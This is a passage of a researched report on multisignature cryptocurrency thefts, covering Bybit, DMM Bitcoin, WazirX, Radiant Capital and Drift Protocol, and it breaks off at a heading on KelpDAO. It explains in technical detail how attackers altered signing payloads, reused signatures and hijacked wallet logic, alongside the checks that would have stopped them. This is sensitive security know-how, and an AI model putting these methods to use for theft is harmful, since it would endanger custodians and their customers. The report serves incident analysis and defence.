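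On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, which infected the developer's Mac. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* cites findings that Safe released in March with Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The project contacted a web domain registered two days earlier. Mandiant knew that in September 2024 the same group had messaged an exchange's developer on Telegram to ask for help with a similar project. The attackers probably tricked Safe's developer too, but they deleted their malware and command history, so investigators could not show how.

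The developer was one of the few people at Safe with higher-level access to its AWS account. Safe required multi-factor authentication, meaning a password and a second proof of identity, every 12 hours for that access, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. After each login, AWS issues a temporary session token that gives access without either proof until it expires. The attackers copied the developer's tokens from the infected Mac and were using them by 5 February. They also tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, which would have let them log in whenever they liked. They could therefore work only while the developer's sessions were active, and they kept to the developer's hours, which also made them harder to notice.

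The attackers spent about twelve days exploring Safe's AWS systems, according to *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security-software company Elastic. Three days before the theft, they placed a malicious contract on Ethereum, which Fang and Werlau (2025) established from the public ledger in *ByBit Billion Dollar Hack Smart Contracts Forensics Timeline*. They then replaced one of Safe{Wallet}'s script files with an altered copy at 15:29:25 UTC on 19 February, according to a report by the security firm Verichains quoted in Richardson (2025), *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*.

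The altered file stayed on the site for two days, until Bybit next moved money out of its cold wallet. Rekt's *Not So Safe* puts the theft at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February and the upload of a clean script at 14:15:13, 98 seconds later.

### What the altered script did

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reproduce and explain the altered code in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, a study by the security consultancy NCC Group. The code changed a transaction only if the address of the Safe in use was one of two on a list, so Safe's other customers noticed nothing. One address was Bybit's cold wallet. The other probably belonged to the attackers, according to the security firm Sygnia, whose findings appear in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The attackers may have used it for a trial run, since Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* says that they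 tested the exploit beforehand.

When a Bybit signer went to sign an ordinary transfer, the code took four steps:

1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer meant to approve.
2. It overwrote the recipient, the amount, the data block, the type of call and the limit on computing costs with fixed values.
3. It sent the altered version to the signer's hardware wallet for signature.
4. When the signature came back, it restored the saved original and attached the signature to that.

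If the signer declined, the code also restored the original, so a refusal left no trace on the page.

A Safe counts signatures towards its threshold only if they cover the same data. The three signers worked in separate browsers, but each browser ran the same script, which inserted the same values, so the signatures matched without the attackers having to coordinate the machines.

The signers did not notice a discrepancy as the approval passed between them. Safe's server receives each proposed transaction and shows it to the remaining owners. Rivas and colleagues inferred that the server had accepted the description of an ordinary transfer with a signature for a different transaction, because the attack, as coded, could not have worked otherwise. The later signers would then have seen the transfer they expected, already approved by a colleague.

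Once three owners had signed, the attackers sent the altered transaction to Ethereum themselves. They could because anyone may submit a signed Safe transaction and Safe's server treats the collected signatures as public. If Bybit had submitted the original transfer with those three signatures, the contract would have rejected it.

### How one approval replaced the wallet's rules

A Safe consists of two contracts. The proxy has the wallet's public address, holds the money and stores the list of owners and the threshold, but it contains almost no code. Its first storage position, slot 0, holds the address of a logic contract, which contains the rules for checking signatures and making payments. Whenever someone uses the wallet, the proxy looks up the address in slot 0 and runs the code there.

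The proxy does this with a delegate call. When one contract makes an ordinary call to another, the second contract's code works on its own storage and money. In a delegate call, the first contract runs the second contract's code on the first contract's storage, with power over the first contract's money. It is like a company whose staff follow an outsider's instructions using the company's own files and bank account. This is safe only if whoever wrote the code can be trusted.

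The logic contract also lets the owners make a further delegate call to any contract they choose, provided that enough of them sign. Fang and Werlau call this "a feature not a bug", and owners do have legitimate uses for it, such as combining several payments in one approval. The attackers used it as follows:

1. They submitted the altered transaction and the three signatures to Bybit's proxy, which ran the logic contract's code as usual.
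2. The logic contract checked the signatures against the altered transaction and found all three valid.
3. Because the transaction asked for a delegate call, the logic contract ran the code of the attackers' contract on the proxy's storage.
4. That code had one working function. It was named "transfer" and took an address and an amount, like the function that moves tokens in an ordinary token contract, but it moved nothing. It wrote the address it received into slot 0.
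5. Slot 0 now pointed to a second contract that the attackers had written, so the proxy ran that contract's code from then on.

The attackers replaced the code that required signatures from three of Bybit's six owners with code they controlled, so they could withdraw everything without another signature. The list of owners and the threshold were still in the proxy's storage, but the new code did not check them. If the attackers had only changed the recipient of the transfer, they would have received just the amount that Bybit meant to move that day.

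Requiring more signatures would not have helped. By the formula used for the earlier wallets, with the same illustrative 1% chance of stealing each key, a thief would obtain three of six keys about once in 51,000 tries. But all the signers used the same website, so the script would have obtained six signatures as easily as three.

### What the signers' screens showed

Nobody has published a recording of the three signers' screens. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed them from the script and the ledger. The middle column below shows their example of an ordinary ether transfer from this wallet, and the right-hand column shows the values that the script inserted and the owners signed.

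| Field | Ordinary transfer, as the web page would describe it | What the hardware wallets signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient ("to") | 0xf89d…aA40, a receiving wallet | 0x9622…7242, the attackers' contract |
| Amount of ether ("value") | The sum to be moved | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to "transfer", with the address 0xbDd0…9516 and the amount 0 |
| Type of call ("operation") | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegate call |
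| Computing limit ("safeTxGas") | 45745 | 45746 |

The transaction in the right-hand column moves no ether and sends a short instruction to an unfamiliar contract. A specialist who read it carefully would have stopped. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) and Rivas and colleagues both report that the web page displayed the legitimate transfer while the hardware wallets received the altered one.

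Hardware wallets are designed partly to guard against infected computers, so they have their own screens. In this theft they protected the keys, but what a screen showed depended on the model. Safe owners sign a structured message under a standard called EIP-712, which lets a wallet display each field by name. When Rivas and colleagues tried the altered transaction on one device that supports the standard, the fields appeared. A device without that support shows no readable fields, so its owner has to sign blind.

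Even the readable version was hard to understand. The device could show that the data field contained a long string of digits and letters, but not that the string was a function call or what the function would do, because the EIP-712 standard does not cover instructions nested inside other instructions. The one plain sign that something was wrong was the 1 in the "operation" field, and a signer would have needed to know that a transfer of ether should have a 0 there.

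The 1 looked less strange because Bybit had used a legitimate delegate call on 14 January to move tokens called mETH out of the wallet. The altered transaction also looked like a token transfer, so a signer who remembered the one in January could have mistaken it for another. But the transfer on 21 February was in ether, which needed no delegate call.

The best evidence of what the signers did comes from Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis, which took part in the investigation. He said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, that they approved the transaction on Ledger hardware wallets without verifying its full details there. After Safe's first statement, Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, publicly asked whether the signers had been unable to read the transaction or had not checked it. Fierman's account answers only part of that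 question because it does not settle how much of the transaction the Ledger screens displayed. Carelessness and unreadable screens may both have contributed.

### What each investigation could establish

In the hours after the theft, many researchers concluded, correctly, that the attackers had falsified what the signers saw, but they wrongly believed the attackers had done this by infecting the signers' own devices. The guess was reasonable, because three thefts in 2024, from DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Radiant Capital, had also involved signers who approved something other than what they intended. The Block also reported that the devices had been infected, and withdrew the claim on 26 February, when the first forensic findings appeared.

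Bybit hired Sygnia and Verichains, which both examined the signers' machines and archived copies of Safe's site. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, explains that Sygnia examined the files Chrome had cached on the three signers' machines. Sygnia found the altered script on every machine that had started or signed the transaction, and compared the files' timestamps with copies of the site in public web archives. Verichains' evidence pointed to Safe's AWS account or an access key for it. The attackers had removed the altered script from Safe's storage within two minutes, but they could not remove it from the signers' browsers or the archives.

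These findings are convincing evidence that the script came from Safe's site, but weaker evidence that nobody had entered Bybit's systems. Sygnia wrote only that it had found no compromise there "thus far", in an interim report for a client that wanted to hear this. Still, the altered script is enough to explain the theft, and nobody has produced evidence of a second break-in.

Neither firm could tell from Bybit's side how the attackers had got into Safe's account. Mandiant, which Safe hired, pieced together the account of the simulator, the stolen tokens and the days of exploration from the developer's laptop and the AWS logs. The logs also showed that the attackers had used a commercial service to hide their location and a version of Linux built for security testing. Mandiant attributed the intrusion to the North Korean group it calls UNC4899, also known as TraderTraitor. The FBI attributed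 the theft to the same group, having earlier used the name TraderTraitor for the malware in the Harmony theft. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the group as a unit within North Korea's main foreign intelligence service.

Rivas and colleagues did not have the laptops or logs, so they worked from the archived script, the attackers' contracts and their own tests of Safe's site. They could show exactly what the code did, but they had to infer what the signers saw. Elastic lists several points that were still unknown after these investigations, including the developer's exact permissions and whether the attackers rebuilt the whole application or overwrote a single file.

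*(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025) reports that Safe denied being hacked on the first night. Safe later admitted that the attackers got in through its developer. This admission is easier to believe because it went against both the earlier denial and Safe's interest in playing down its part, and because it matches the findings of Bybit's investigators.

### Bybit and Safe on responsibility

Bybit blamed its supplier, Safe. On 27 February, Bybit (2025) announced that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to enter Safe's systems and "totally deceive signers", and that both forensic firms had found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. Bybit had already moved most of its remaining funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft. In June, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) again attributed the theft to a compromised outside service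 and announced more than 50 new security measures.

Safe accepted that the attackers had used its developer's machine, but its wallet team said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the contracts or in the source code of the website and its services (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). The team said that it had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all credentials, and asked users to exercise extreme caution when signing. In March Safe called the difficulty of verifying a transaction "an industry-wide issue". A person familiar with the matter told CoinDesk (2025) that the theft would have been impossible if Bybit had not signed blind.

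Safe's statement about its source code is probably true, but it has little bearing on the theft, because the attackers replaced the finished file on the live site and did not need a flaw in the code. Safe said that before the theft it had required several colleagues to review each change to production and had managed its infrastructure separately from its source code. Neither rule stopped someone with the right AWS permissions from changing the stored file directly. After the theft, *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* found a different weakness in Safe's public code repository, which still used one mechanism to upload both test versions and live releases. An attacker with one developer's access token could have captured the repository's secrets by proposing a modified automation file. There is no sign that Bybit's attackers used this route, but it too would have given an attacker far more access than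 one person's credentials should allow.

Outside experts divided the blame in much the same way as the two companies. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reported that the analyst known as Hasu still held Bybit at fault, because a custodian should always assume that the web page is compromised. Jameson Lopp, a bitcoin engineer, and Mudit Gupta, who had analysed the Harmony theft, criticised a setup that let one developer change the live site.

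Hasu's argument is stronger as advice to custodians than as a defence of Safe. Bybit was responsible for more than a billion dollars of its customers' money, and its signers were the last people who could stop the transfer. Although Bybit could not secure Safe's laptops, it could have chosen not to depend on them. But Safe sold its service to people who needed its web page because they could not read the raw data, and a stolen login from one of Safe's own developers could be used to alter that page. Other large projects also used Safe, including the lending service Aave. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes Michael Lewellen of the security firm Blockaid as saying that the attackers could have done far more damage by targeting them too.

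Bybit borrowed money to cover the shortfall and told customers they would lose nothing. By 20 March 2025 the thieves had exchanged about 86% of the ether for bitcoin, according to the Wilson Center. Bybit (2026) reported in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, together about 5% of the loss. It also announced a lawsuit in a US federal court against North Korea, its intelligence bureau and the Lazarus Group, and said the court had ordered a freeze on the identified stolen assets.

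### The check that would have revealed the change

Any one of the signers could have exposed the fraud by comparing two hashes before signing. The first is the hash of the intended transfer, calculated on a separate computer with a program that does not come from Safe's website. The second is the hash shown on the hardware wallet's own screen. The attackers had changed five fields, so the hashes would not have matched. The signer would not have needed to understand delegate calls or read any encoded data. Lewellen likewise said that signers should verify sensitive transactions independently of the web interface.

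The details for the comparison have to come from Bybit's own record of the transfer. Copying them from Safe's page would also have worked in this theft, because the page still described the original transfer, but a more careful attacker could have changed that description too.

Any one signer could have stopped the theft by making this comparison and raising the alarm, so three signers could have offered more protection than one. If each had made the comparison half the time, independently of the others, all three would have skipped it only one time in eight. In practice, colleagues who follow the same company procedure will probably all make the comparison or all skip it, so the procedure has to require it.

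Other proposed safeguards would have been less certain to work. The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals, but Bybit's owners signed a transaction with an amount of zero, and the large withdrawals came only after the attackers had replaced the wallet's rules. A delay would have had to cover every transaction. The Wilson Center also recommends simulating a transaction's effects before signing. This works if the simulation uses the data that the device is about to sign, but a simulation of what the web page displayed would have shown a harmless transfer.

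Bybit also used an automated AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals. Communications of the ACM notes that it was probably not designed to watch a supplier's developer or inspect changes to the supplier's web page. It looked for unusual behaviour, and authorised people making a routine transfer would not have seemed unusual.

Safe's server could have caught the mismatch when it received the first signature, which would have stopped this version of the attack before the second signer approved anything. By the time Rivas and colleagues tested the site, it rejected any proposal whose signature did not match its description. But the attackers controlled the code in the signers' browsers, so they could have evaded this check by leaving the altered transaction on the server and falsifying only the display. A browser can also refuse a script whose fingerprint differs from the one listed on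 the web page, but this doesn't help if the attackers can edit the page too.

Rivas and colleagues thought that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only send ether and ordinary tokens. Without a delegate call to arbitrary code, the attackers could still have diverted a transfer, but they could not have replaced the wallet's rules with a single approval. The simpler contract's messages would also have been easier to show in full on a hardware wallet, where a signer could have read the recipient and amount.

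## DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Radiant Capital, 2024: the same deception by three other routes

Bybit's attackers tampered with a supplier's web page to get a quorum to approve the wrong transaction. Attackers had done much the same to three other companies in 2024, each time by a different route. In May they took about $305 million from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, after breaking into its wallet vendor. In July they took more than $230 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange whose custodian held one of the keys. In October they took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, after infecting its developers' computers.

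### DMM Bitcoin: a stolen session at the vendor

DMM Bitcoin detected the theft of 4,502.9 bitcoin at about 1:26 p.m. on 31 May 2024, according to the company notice quoted in Red Sky Alliance's *Where are my Bitcoins?* Japan's finance minister put the loss at about 48.2 billion yen, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2024). The FBI put it at $308 million, and CoinDesk's *North Korea Blamed for May's $305M Hack on Japanese Crypto Exchange DMM* (2024) put it at $305 million. The dollar figures differ because they use different prices for the same number of bitcoin.

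The cause took almost seven months to emerge. In September the FSA ordered DMM to identify it and strengthen its risk management, as Jiji Press' *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss* reported. On 22 November the FSA told the exchanges' industry body that it had found serious deficiencies at DMM but that the cause was still unknown. The FBI, the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre and Japan's National Police Agency published their explanation on 24 December.

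Investigators traced the DMM Bitcoin theft to Ginco, a Japanese company that supplies wallet software to businesses. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024) quotes their account that in late March a North Korean operative posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. The operative sent a link to malicious code disguised as a test for job applicants, and the employee copied the code.

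By mid-May the attackers were using the employee's session cookies to impersonate the employee and enter Ginco's unencrypted communications system, according to the passage quoted by The Hacker News (2024). A session cookie keeps a browser logged in to a website, so anyone who copies it can act as that user, as with the tokens stolen from Safe's developer. The agencies said the attackers "likely" used this access in late May to alter a legitimate transaction request from a DMM employee.

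The agencies described the most important step only as "likely". They did not disclose how many keys a DMM withdrawal required, what its signers saw or which details the attackers changed. If the attackers changed only the payload, the hash comparison that would have exposed the Bybit fraud would have worked here too. If they changed the request before the signers received it, the screen and the payload would have shown the same false details. To detect the change, a signer would have had to get the original details from the employee who made the request, through a channel that did not run through Ginco.

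In early December The Paypers still attributed the theft to a server breach and a stolen private key. The agencies' account involves no stolen key, and it is better evidence because it draws on a Japanese police investigation. The agencies attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI later held responsible for the Bybit theft. DMM Bitcoin stopped trying to revive its business and arranged to transfer its customers to another exchange, SBI VC Trade, by March 2025.

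### WazirX: four signatures from two companies

WazirX kept the stolen funds in a Safe with six owners and a threshold of four. WazirX employees held five of the keys. Liminal, a custody company, held the sixth in a hardware security module, a device that stores a key and signs without releasing it. According to WazirX's statement of 18 July 2024, quoted by Invezz (2024), a transfer typically needed approval from three WazirX signers, all using Ledger hardware wallets, and then from Liminal. Liminal also ran the interface on which WazirX prepared its transfers and maintained a list of approved destination addresses.

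The thieves emptied the wallet that day. PYMNTS reported that WazirX put the loss at more than $230 million and called it a force majeure event. According to Entrackr (2024), the company suspected that attackers had replaced the payload with one that transferred control of the wallet. As at Bybit, the thieves gave their own contract control of the wallet and then withdrew the money without further approvals.

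Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* gives the most detailed account of how the attackers collected the signatures:

1. A WazirX signer tried to send some GALA, a kind of token. Liminal's server had prepared the transaction and its hash, but the signature that came back was for a different transaction. The server rejected it and showed the signer an error.
2. A second signer tried to send GALA and got the same error for the same reason.
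3. The first signer started a transfer of USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, which collected two valid signatures. The third signer's device then signed the malicious transaction instead. Liminal's signer added its own signature and submitted the transfer, which failed on Ethereum because the third signature did not match.
4. The attackers now had three signatures on one malicious transaction. They submitted it to Liminal, perhaps through a signer's open login session, and Liminal's signer supplied the fourth.

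The signers saw what looked like three failed transfers. But a signature is usable as soon as a device has produced it, even if a server then rejects the transaction. A Safe gives each transaction a serial number, and a transaction that fails the signature check does not use up its number. The malicious transaction carried the number of the failed USDT transfer, so the contract still accepted it. WazirX could have made the captured signatures useless by executing any other transaction with that number first, but someone would have had to realise that an error message could mean a stolen approval.

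### Why Liminal's signature did not stop the theft

Liminal explained that it provides the final signature once the client's signatures have arrived, so its signature was not an independent check. If each key has the illustrative 1% chance of compromise used for the earlier wallets, a thief who needed three of WazirX's five keys and also had to compromise Liminal separately would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of success. If Liminal signs whatever three WazirX signers have signed, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, the same as for a 3-of-5 wallet with no custodian.

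The list of approved addresses should have provided a separate check. Liminal wrote that the attackers had put legitimate details in the fields that its policy checks used, which means the software checked a description that differed from the transaction the key signed. All the signatures in a Safe transfer must cover the same transaction, so Liminal's key must have signed the malicious one. The payload that Liminal's system was about to sign therefore contained the information needed to refuse it.

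WazirX made a similar argument. Inc42's *WazirX’s Crypto Heist* reports that the exchange found the malicious transaction had gone to an address not on the list, and said Liminal's firewall should have blocked it. WazirX was right about this regardless of whose computers the attackers had entered. Liminal's server had also rejected two signatures that did not match the transactions it had prepared. Liminal describes the error messages that followed but mentions no alarm, and continued signing for the same wallet.

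Using the vendor as a co-signer also meant that one company, Liminal, prepared the transactions, displayed them, checked the destinations and held a key. An intruder with enough control of Liminal's systems could have falsified what the three WazirX signers saw and then obtained the fourth signature from those same systems. A co-signer helps if it gets the details of the transfer from a source other than the signers' interface and compares them with the exact data it is about to sign.

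### Whose systems were at fault

WazirX and Liminal each blamed the other. WazirX said on the first day that Liminal's interface had displayed something different from what its employees signed. A week later it announced that it had found no evidence that its signers' machines were compromised, as CryptoSlate's *WazirX finds no evidence of compromised devices, blames Liminal security* reported. It tentatively concluded that the attack had probably originated in Liminal's infrastructure. Liminal blamed three infected computers at WazirX, pointing out that the mismatched signatures had come from those machines and that other customers' wallets and WazirX's other Safes created on Liminal's platform were untouched.

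The Bybit theft shows a weakness in Liminal's evidence. In that theft, an altered script from the supplier's site made three apparently clean computers send the wrong transaction for signing, without affecting any other customer. If attackers had altered Liminal's page for just one wallet, Liminal's logs could have shown the same mismatches. Liminal also said its infrastructure had not been breached while its own list of security measures marked the audits of its access logs and its transaction-verification code as "ongoing". It kept the detailed logs and screenshots out of the public version of its report.

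WazirX's evidence was no more conclusive. Its investigation was preliminary, and finding no malware does not prove there was none, because attackers can delete their tools, as they did on the Safe developer's laptop. Both companies also had a financial interest in the answer. They agree in their published accounts that three people signed a transaction they did not intend to sign and that Liminal's key then signed it too. The accounts do not establish where the attackers switched the transaction or who they were, although BW Businessworld noted speculation about the Lazarus Group.

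### Radiant Capital: malware and routine errors

Radiant Capital let people lend and borrow cryptocurrency across several blockchains. Halborn reports that three of eleven signers could approve important changes to its contracts. On 11 September 2024, one of its developers received a Telegram message that seemed to come from a trusted former contractor. The message linked to a zipped PDF about the contractor's supposed new work auditing smart contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*.

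Such requests were normal, so the developer shared the file with colleagues for comments, and it infected several of their computers (SecurityWeek). The file displayed a convincing document while it installed INLETDRIFT, a program that gave the attackers continuing access to a Mac. No one noticed the malware for five weeks.

On 16 October, Radiant's signers believed they were approving a routine adjustment of emissions, the tokens the service pays out as rewards, according to CryptoPotato's *Radiant Capital Releases Post-Mortem Analysis of $50M Attack*. Their computers displayed that adjustment in Safe{Wallet} but sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets. Deloitte Tohmatsu explains that this transaction handed over control of the lending pools that held users' money, and that the signers approved it on Ledger devices without checking its full contents.

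According to Halborn, the errors did not worry anyone because occasional transaction failures were normal at Radiant, so the attackers could collect signatures on malicious transactions without obviously disrupting the approval process. Deloitte Tohmatsu, relying on a secondary account, dates the creation of the altered transaction to 14:47 UTC and the theft to 17:09. If those times are right, Radiant had almost two and a half hours to treat the failures as a warning.

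Radiant's signers simulated the transaction in Tenderly, a service that predicts what a transaction will do. Bybit's signers are not known to have run such a check. CoinDesk reported that neither the simulation nor the Radiant signers' other checks revealed an obvious discrepancy. They most likely simulated the harmless transaction shown on their screens, not the one sent to their hardware wallets.

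The software developer banteg went further in defending the signers. In a comment quoted in *One PDF, $50M Gone*, a blog post by the wallet seller OneKey, he wrote that to his knowledge they had followed best practice, used different combinations of operating systems and hardware wallets, and simulated every transaction. He was an outside observer, and his claim about operating systems is hard to reconcile with malware built for Macs unless the attackers also had other tools. But Radiant's account supports him on the simulations, so the signers cannot have been simply careless.

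Some reports describe the attack as a theft of private keys. CoinDesk wrote that the hackers gained control of several keys through the infected computers. In Radiant's own account, malware sent malicious transactions to the hardware wallets for signature, which the attackers could have done without holding any key.

Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* reports that the thieves took $48 million in the attack itself and another $5 million to $6 million through open approvals. An approval is a standing permission for a contract to move tokens out of a user's wallet, so users who had never revoked theirs could lose money they had not deposited with Radiant. This is the same weakness as the forgotten allowlist entry at Ronin, but spread across many users.

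Radiant hired Mandiant, which attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC4736. The Record reports that the group is also known as AppleJeus or Citrine Sleet and belongs to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Mandiant uses a different name, UNC4899, for the group behind the Bybit theft. The investigation was incomplete when Radiant published this finding in December.

After the theft, Radiant reduced its signers from eleven to seven and raised the threshold from three to four, according to Digital Money Box (2024). Both changes help, because attackers have fewer people to target and must compromise more of them. But the changes help much less if the signers share files. If an infected document passed around the team had a one-half chance of compromising each signer's computer, the attackers would reach a quorum 97% of the time under the old rule and 50% under the new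 one.

In a later post, Liminal defended itself by saying the method used against Radiant was exactly the same as at WazirX, with three Ledger users, mismatched signatures, rejected transactions and a contract upgrade to seize control. The two thefts do resemble each other, and the Radiant theft shows that attackers can infect enough signers' computers to carry out such a theft. But an altered vendor page can produce the same mismatches, so the comparison does not settle Liminal's dispute with WazirX.

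### Where the attackers made the switch

| Theft | Approvals required | Where the attackers altered the transaction | What they had to break into |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | Not disclosed | Probably in the vendor's communications system | One vendor employee's session |
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6, the last one automatic | Disputed: the vendor's interface or the signers' computers | The vendor, or three computers |
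| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | On the signers' computers | Three computers, reached through one shared file |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 of 6 | In the vendor's web page | One vendor developer's laptop |

Requiring more signatures makes a theft harder only if the attackers have to alter the transaction separately on each signer's computer. Radiant's attackers had to infect three machines, and would have had to infect six if the rule had required six signatures. At Bybit, and perhaps at DMM, one intrusion at the vendor reached everyone who relied on it.

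Where the tampering happens also determines which checks work. A separate, clean computer would have shown Radiant's signers the wrong payload before they approved it, but it would not have helped Bybit's signers if they had loaded the same altered page on it. The hash comparison would have worked in both cases, and at DMM too if the company's own record of the transfer had not passed through Ginco.

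### What was public before the Bybit theft

By the end of July 2024, Safe users could have learned from WazirX's and Liminal's statements that three people with hardware wallets had signed away control of a Safe while trying to make ordinary transfers. Radiant added in October that attackers had falsified the display of Safe{Wallet}, the application Bybit used. According to CryptoSlate, Radiant warned in its 18 October report that other protocols could be vulnerable to similar attacks. In its December update, based on Mandiant's work, Radiant called for industry-wide improvements in how people verify transactions.

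These accounts should have been enough to make Bybit require an independent check of every transaction from its cold wallet, although Bybit could not have learned from them that the next attack would come through Safe's own website. Because Radiant's attackers had infected the signers' computers, a company might have drawn the obvious lesson and concentrated on securing its own machines, but Bybit's appear to have been clean.

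The warning about vendors came on 24 December 2024, when the agencies described the intrusion at Ginco. The same day, Japan's police (NPA), cybersecurity centre (NISC) and financial regulator (FSA) issued practical advice in *Cyberattacks by the North Korea-Backed Group TraderTraitor* (2024). It described attackers who asked programmers to fix a faulty project with malicious code hidden in it, stole session cookies from the infected computer and then looked for whatever the victim's permissions would let them steal. Six weeks later, a Safe developer ran a project containing malicious code, and the attackers copied the developer's session tokens.

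The agencies told administrators to look for connections to recently registered web domains, logins through services that hide a user's location, and logins that did not seem to come from the employee's work computer. Safe's attackers left all three kinds of trace. The agencies also suggested checking for logins outside an employee's usual hours, but this would not have caught Safe's attackers, who kept to the developer's schedule.

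The FSA had also asked Japan's exchanges in September to review their protection against theft, including how they managed cold wallets (the FSA's *Warning and Request for Self-Inspection on Crypto-Asset Outflow Risks* (2024)). In December it asked them to check their wallet controls again in light of the new findings. Bybit and Safe were outside the FSA's supervision. The English version of the police advice, FSA's *Alert*, was a one-page summary that left out the list of checks and referred readers to the Japanese website for details.

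## The Drift Protocol and KelpDAO thefts of April 2026

Two thefts in April 2026 again relied on valid signatures, and investigators have found no evidence that the thieves stole a signing key in either. On 1 April thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, after two people approved transactions that gave away control of it. On 18 April thieves took about $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn rewards. A verification program had confirmed a transfer that never happened.

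### Two approvals and no delay at Drift

Drift's contracts held its users' money and paid withdrawals without anyone's approval. A five-member Security Council could change the contracts' settings, such as which tokens users could borrow against. Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an article by lawyers, reports that any two members could approve a change and that it took effect instantly.

This arrangement was only days old. According to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, Drift replaced four of the five signers in a planned change in late March and lowered the threshold from three approvals to two. By the formula used for the earlier wallets, with a 1% chance of compromising each signer, this made an attacker about 100 times more likely to obtain a quorum. *Inside the Drift Exploit*, by the security vendor Range, adds that the change removed a delay on administrative actions, "typically 24 to 72 hours".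 Drift's updates do not mention an earlier delay, but its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) lists delays among the safeguards it was adding, so it probably had none on the day of the theft.

### Six months of meetings

In a preliminary account published days after the theft, Drift wrote that people posing as a trading firm had first approached its contributors at a large industry conference in about autumn 2025. They claimed that they wanted to use the exchange. They set up a Telegram group, discussed trading strategies for months and met contributors again at conferences in several countries. In December and January they opened a vault (a managed pool of funds) on Drift and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. The people who came to the meetings were not North Korean, though Drift suspected they worked for North Korea.

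The group shared links to its software, as trading firms routinely do. Drift thought that a code repository from the group might have infected one contributor's computer. A known flaw in two code editors, it suggested, might have let the malicious code run as soon as someone opened the folder. A second contributor had installed an app that the group presented as its wallet. The group's chats and malware disappeared as the theft took place. Drift called all these findings preliminary.

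### Approvals held for later use

A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after it is prepared, because it must refer to a recent block of the ledger. A signer who needs longer can use a durable nonce, a number stored in a special account that replaces the reference. The signed transaction then stays valid until someone uses it or changes the number. This helps people who sign on offline devices, but it also lets a thief who obtains a signed transaction choose when to use it.

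According to c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the thieves had created durable nonce accounts for two council members by 23 March. After the council changed, they needed approvals that the new council's rules would accept. Blockaid, a company that sells transaction checks, says in *$285M Gone* that they obtained a signed transaction from a member of the new council on 30 March and then had the two approvals they needed. The other approval may have come from the one member who stayed on, but the published accounts do not settle this. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* says the thieves collected the approvals months ahead, but this does not match the dates on the public ledger.

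At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the thieves submitted the two transactions four slots (about two seconds) apart. The first created a proposal to transfer administrative control and approved it. The second added another approval and carried out the transfer.

Without durable nonces, the thieves would have had to submit the first approval within about 90 seconds of the member signing it, so the proposal would have been on the public ledger while they obtained the second approval. Instead, they kept both approvals private until they could use them together. Rekt lists two of the nonce accounts as controlled by the attackers, so a member who changed their mind may have been unable to cancel their approval.

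A delay would have helped only if it had started when the approvals reached the ledger, because one that started at signing would already have passed. A 24-hour delay from 16:05 would have given the other three members time to see the proposal and stop it, provided someone was watching for it.

It is still unclear what the two members thought they were signing. In its first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift said that the attackers had used pre-signed transactions and that there was no evidence of stolen seed phrases. BlockSec attributed the approvals to "phishing or misleading signing requests". An infected computer could also have swapped the payload, as at Radiant Capital. This would fit Drift's suspicion that contributors' devices were compromised. The remedies Drift later announced are consistent with both explanations. Signers must use dedicated devices and check each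 transaction outside the main signing interface, and they can no longer use durable nonces.

### A worthless token as collateral

The thieves had prepared a token called CVT, minting about 750 million units and trading it with themselves to produce a steady price of about $1. Once they controlled the council's powers, they made CVT acceptable as collateral, raised its recorded price and loosened the limits on withdrawals. They then borrowed real assets against it, taking them in 12 minutes, according to Nexus Mutual.

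Drift paused its contracts at 18:31:47 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover. It has since put the loss at $295,426,725.97, about $10 million more than the figure in most news reports. More than half of the loss was in JLP, a token that represents a share in another Solana exchange's pool. Mondaq reports that at least 20 other protocols suffered disruption or losses.

### One verifier for KelpDAO's bridge

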